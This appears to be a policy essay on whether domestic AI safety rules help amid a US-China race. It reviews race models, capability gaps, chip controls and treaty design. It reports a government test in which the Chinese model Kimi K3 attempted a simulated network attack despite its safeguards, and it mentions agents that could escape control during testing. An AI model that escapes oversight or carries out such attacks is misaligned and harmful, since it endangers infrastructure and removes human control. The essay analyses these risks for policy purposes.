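A follower doesn't always cut corners on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't deploy unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower has a real chance of winning, it deploys before the technology is safe, and in that case catching up lowers the shared risk. In the model, making a technology somewhat safer can also tempt states to deploy riskier versions, which cancels some or all of the benefit. A country that publishes its verification tools should therefore worry that a tool could make a dangerous agent look just safe enough to use.

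*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game that illustrates the incentive to exploit a careful rival. If both players develop safely, each earns 59. If only one does, it earns 5.4, while the unsafe player earns 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its winnings. If a domestic law forced one player to develop safely, the other would still earn more on average by developing unsafely, unless its chance of disaster were above about 52%.

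Researchers disagree about whether the risk of a large enough catastrophe would make rival states hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they race however large the catastrophe would be. A state that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes one, so the size of the harm doesn't affect the decision about who goes first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, model two states that each either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause. They find that pausing is better for both if the catastrophe would be severe enough.

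The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Restraint achieves little if a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system a month later, but it may achieve a lot if the rival is well behind or also fears a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome they call Subversion. This happens when the leader fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower fears catastrophe less and sees a small chance to overtake. Of their cases, this is the closest to a country with strict domestic rules and a rival with none. The leader knows the follower will race, but pausing is still in the leader's interest.

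They argue that concern about the danger is growing, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Part of their evidence is polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but this is poor evidence about the views of China's leaders.

Two rivals might also slow down together without any law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then cut their profit growth by five percentage points. In the simplest version of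 the model, both firms would be better off keeping to that pace if racing carried an annual risk of disaster above about 5%.

Even when firms would be better off if they all showed restraint, each still has to resist pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason for a country to fund verification even if its rival ignores the results. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the findings might also apply to the United States and China.

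Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before others respond. The earlier finding that ignorance is safer seems to conflict with this, but it comes from the 2013 model, in which teams choose their level of safety only once and can't punish a rival later. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also qualifies that finding. In its model, states are usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. On balance, a domestic law requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do would probably help, particularly if the rival country had a similar law.

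### How long the American lead lasts

Supporters of domestic rules can reply that the United States hosts the leading developers, so American law covers the most dangerous systems first. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,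 scored 47 and came twelfth.

Some reports described the gap as narrowing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record, and Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as catching up in September. The choice of tests explains some of the difference. Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. A gap of seven to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026, with a larger gap on the long, difficult tasks that matter most for autonomous agents.

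If American developers had a seven-month lead and nothing slowed their rivals, a rule that delayed them by three months would leave them four months ahead, while a one-year delay would put them five months behind. A rule that delays only public release shortens the lead less, because developers can keep working internally, though their internal agents can still escape during tests. A lead also improves safety only if developers use the time to make their systems safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so a country that tries to keep its whole lead gets little safety from it.

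A foreign system can do harm without matching the best American one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, describes how British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They told it to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, but finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, after which no government could recall it.

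*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many developers, a promise from one Chinese company, or even the failure of one, would do little to remove the danger.

American rules could slow foreign developers indirectly by limiting distillation, in which a developer catches up by training its model on a stronger model's answers. 祁 recounts Anthropic's disclosure in February that teams it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Only Anthropic has made this attribution, and nobody knows how much the practice improved Chinese models. But a domestic law requiring developers to guard against distillation would be one of the few that could reduce capabilities abroad. It would be useful only in countries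 with models worth copying, so it offers little to Japan or Brazil.

### Defending the target

A country can also make itself harder to attack. The island can require a proof that no message from outside the control room can change a command to its power stations. The agent's owner still pays nothing for trying, but an attempt is less likely to work, and so less likely to be worth making. If verified software at home stopped half of the harm from foreign agents, the expected total in the earlier example would fall from $105 million to $55 million. Licensing and purchasing rules are well suited to this because they apply to the target's operator, who can't move abroad.

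The tests of Kimi K3 support this approach. The network it broke into had no active defenders and contained a path the testers had left open on purpose. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code. The most capable American models did so on 20 flaws on average. If Chinese models trail by seven to nine months, many foreign attackers will probably have that ability by mid-2027, and a license that phases in verified software over ten years would be too slow.

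Defensive proofs work against any attacker, including a domestic criminal or an escaped agent that nobody owns, but they don't cover every route of attack. An agent can still persuade an employee to hand over a password, enter through a supplier's unverified software, or feed false readings to the sensors that a grid monitor relies on. The defender has to find every such route because an attacker needs only one.

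Some harms don't involve the target's software. A laboratory abroad could use an AI to design a virus, and verifying a hospital's computers would not keep that virus out of the hospital. Domestic screening of DNA orders wouldn't help if the laboratory bought its DNA elsewhere. Verified infrastructure is therefore a good defense against foreign hacking, but it offers little protection from the catastrophes that most worry supporters of guaranteed-safe AI.

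### China's own rules

Other governments may restrict AI for their own reasons. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs official clearance before it launches.

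The accompanying technical standard requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but does not set detailed tests.

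These rules, which resemble a license to sell, show that a government can impose checks before launch while its companies compete with foreign ones. But their main purpose is to control political content, and they require tests on samples of answers, which don't prove anything about what an agent can do. They also exempt research, internal use and services that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an agent that a Chinese company used only against the island. The developer of Kimi K3 operates under these rules, yet the model's safeguards still allowed attempts at hacking.

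China has its own reasons to go further. A government that puts such weight on control is unlikely to welcome agents that nobody can shut down, and Chinese authorities published a nonbinding framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of control over AI. Since Chinese developers are the followers, the race model suggests that a binding Chinese minimum safety standard for agents would help more than another American one. The existing rules contain nothing close to such a standard, and American companies couldn't rely on it without a way to check compliance.

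### Controls on chips

Export controls are another measure a country can adopt without a treaty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the chips it allows have changed several times. 祁 and Ahmed both name the controls as one cause of the recent gap. 祁 explains that the controls now affect more than a model's initial training, because developers train agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power.

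Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. Aguirre points out that only ASML makes the machines that etch AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. He would also build conditions into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a signed message. Because no reply can travel faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds would mean the chip was within 1,500 kilometers of the sender. A seller could also license a limited amount of computing, after which the chip would need new permission to continue. Aguirre has in mind a hybrid of law and hardware, in which conditions like these could give a domestic law some force in a foreign data center.

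In the race model, chip controls widen the leader's lead, which can make the winner less safe when a safety rule binds only the leader. With a safety floor of 0.8, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the winner's safety from 0.7 to 0.3, because the follower would still win but would have to drop more precautions to do so. Widening it from 0.5 to 0.85 would raise the winner's safety from 0.3 to 0.85, because the leader would then win. Nobody can convert a lead of seven months into the model's units, so it's unclear which case applies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* raises a similar concern about a hostile rival that is behind but still has a chance.

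Controls also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present performance in about two and a half years. Controls do not restrict models that anyone can already download, and they encourage China to build its own chip industry. They can delay a dangerous system abroad, but they give its developer no reason to make it safer.

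Few governments have this tool. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and a handful of others control parts of the supply chain, while a country like Austria could only ask them to act.

### Whether domestic rules help a later agreement

A country that has already regulated its own developers may find it easier to sign a treaty, because its companies would lose less and would want competitors to face the same costs. Shipping offers an encouraging precedent. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls to use American ports, and an international rule followed in 1992. But the United States had leverage because shipowners needed its ports, while the island had none over the agent's owner, who needed nothing from it.

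Domestic rules also produce things an international agreement would need, such as trained inspectors, standard ways to measure computing power and proof checkers that a rival could run itself. In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh cite the letter along with Amodei's call for slower development, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect these executives' companies from competition.

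The opposite worry is that a country gives up its bargaining position by acting first. If it already restrains its developers, a rival gets the benefit without offering anything. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one kind of deal that could be at risk, in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is within a certain range. A domestic rule that slows the leader by several months could move the gap into or out of that range.

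Refusing to regulate AI at home doesn't seem to have led to much cooperation abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI as an arms race weakens both regulation and cooperation, because governments that fear losing hold back from making rules and sign only vague international promises. The only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety was to meet again, and the G7's reports on the risks of advanced AI are voluntary.

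The kind of domestic rule probably matters more than whether a country acts first. Requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do would help a rival trust a later agreement, if inspectors could verify the disclosures. Chip controls are more likely to increase the hostility that makes races dangerous, though a government could offer to relax them as part of a deal. National certificates could also make an agreement harder to reach if each country's companies became attached to a different standard.

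A legislature can keep some bargaining power by writing a rule in two parts. The first would apply at once and cover measures worth having whatever rival countries do, such as verified monitors on power grids. The second would set a stricter minimum safety standard for general agents, taking effect only when named countries adopted an equivalent standard that inspectors could check. Developers would know in advance what they might have to meet, and a foreign government would gain something specific by agreeing. But until the named countries adopted the standard, general agents at home would face only the weaker rule.
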